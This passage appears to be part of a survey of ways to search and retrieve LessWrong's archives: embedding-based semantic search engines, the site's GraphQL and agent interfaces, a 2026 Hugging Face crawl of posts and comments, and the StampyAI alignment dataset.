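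Several people outside the LessWrong team have built search engines that match documents by meaning. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* explains how one works. The program splits each document into short passages and uses an AI model to turn each passage into 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then averages the passages' numbers to get one set for the whole document. When a user enters the address of a post, the program returns the 100 documents with the closest averages.

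This engine covers 36,220 LessWrong posts but leaves out any with a score below 5. That cutoff is a sensible way to exclude spam, but it would also have excluded "Density Zero Exploration", which had a score of 4 in 2024. The engine also includes Overcoming Bias, so in principle it could show Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts from the 2008 debate together, although the first move separated them.

*Semantic search over every LessWrong post* announced a later engine that accepts any pasted text, and the announcement mentions no minimum score. The first engine's developer replied that existing search methods were "quite imprecise" and that LessWrong should build in such a search. He has an obvious interest in the idea, but it would help imported posts more than most. A third tool, Scry, which its developer announced in *Show LW*, combines search by meaning with exact conditions. A historian could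 use it to find low-scoring posts from 2015 to 2017 that resemble Garrabrant's.

### The programming interface and the datasets

People can also request records through LessWrong's programming interface instead of its pages, as GreaterWrong does. The interface uses GraphQL, a language in which each request lists the fields to return, such as a post's title, date and score. According to Rice's tutorial, a program can request one item by its identifier or a list through a "view", a filter and sorting order that LessWrong's developers have written in advance.

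Programs can't define their own views, so some queries are hard or impossible to run directly. Rice's examples include finding all of one user's replies to another. To collect Hanson's replies to Yudkowsky, someone would have to download the comments and match them up.

LessWrong now also has a simpler interface for AI agents, with routes for posts, comments, tags, users and sequences. It returns at most 100 items per list. One option shortens posts by omitting some heavy media, tables and mathematics, which makes it unsuitable for reading the old forum's posts with an agent.

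The May 2026 crawl on Hugging Face contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. Its earliest comment is from 22 November 2006, two days after Overcoming Bias published its first post, so the crawl evidently includes comments that came with Yudkowsky's essays. Its earliest post is dated 1 January 2005, before either site existed, so the date on a LessWrong post or comment may not be when it appeared there.

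The records also have a field called `legacyId` for an item's old LessWrong identifier. This suggests that LessWrong's redirects look up old numbers saved in the new records. An outsider could also use the field to build a table of old and new addresses, and repair links with it if the redirects failed.

The crawl is probably also missing comments on posts that the public cannot see, because its maker collected comments through their posts. About 3% of the posts have no author, and according to the documentation, older imported material may have missing author details and odd formatting. The dataset's listed fields do not include tags, sequences or Alignment Forum scores, all of which help people find posts.

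An older collection, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, includes only "selected posts" from LessWrong but also covers the Alignment Forum. It may be more useful for finding work from the Agent Foundations Forum than for finding early LessWrong posts.

The documentation for the 2026 crawl does not mention the Agent Foundations Forum. The crawl probably includes the forum's posts, because they share LessWrong's database and the crawl had no minimum score. Anyone who downloads the data can check by looking for 24-character identifiers and comparing the titles with saved pages from the old forum.
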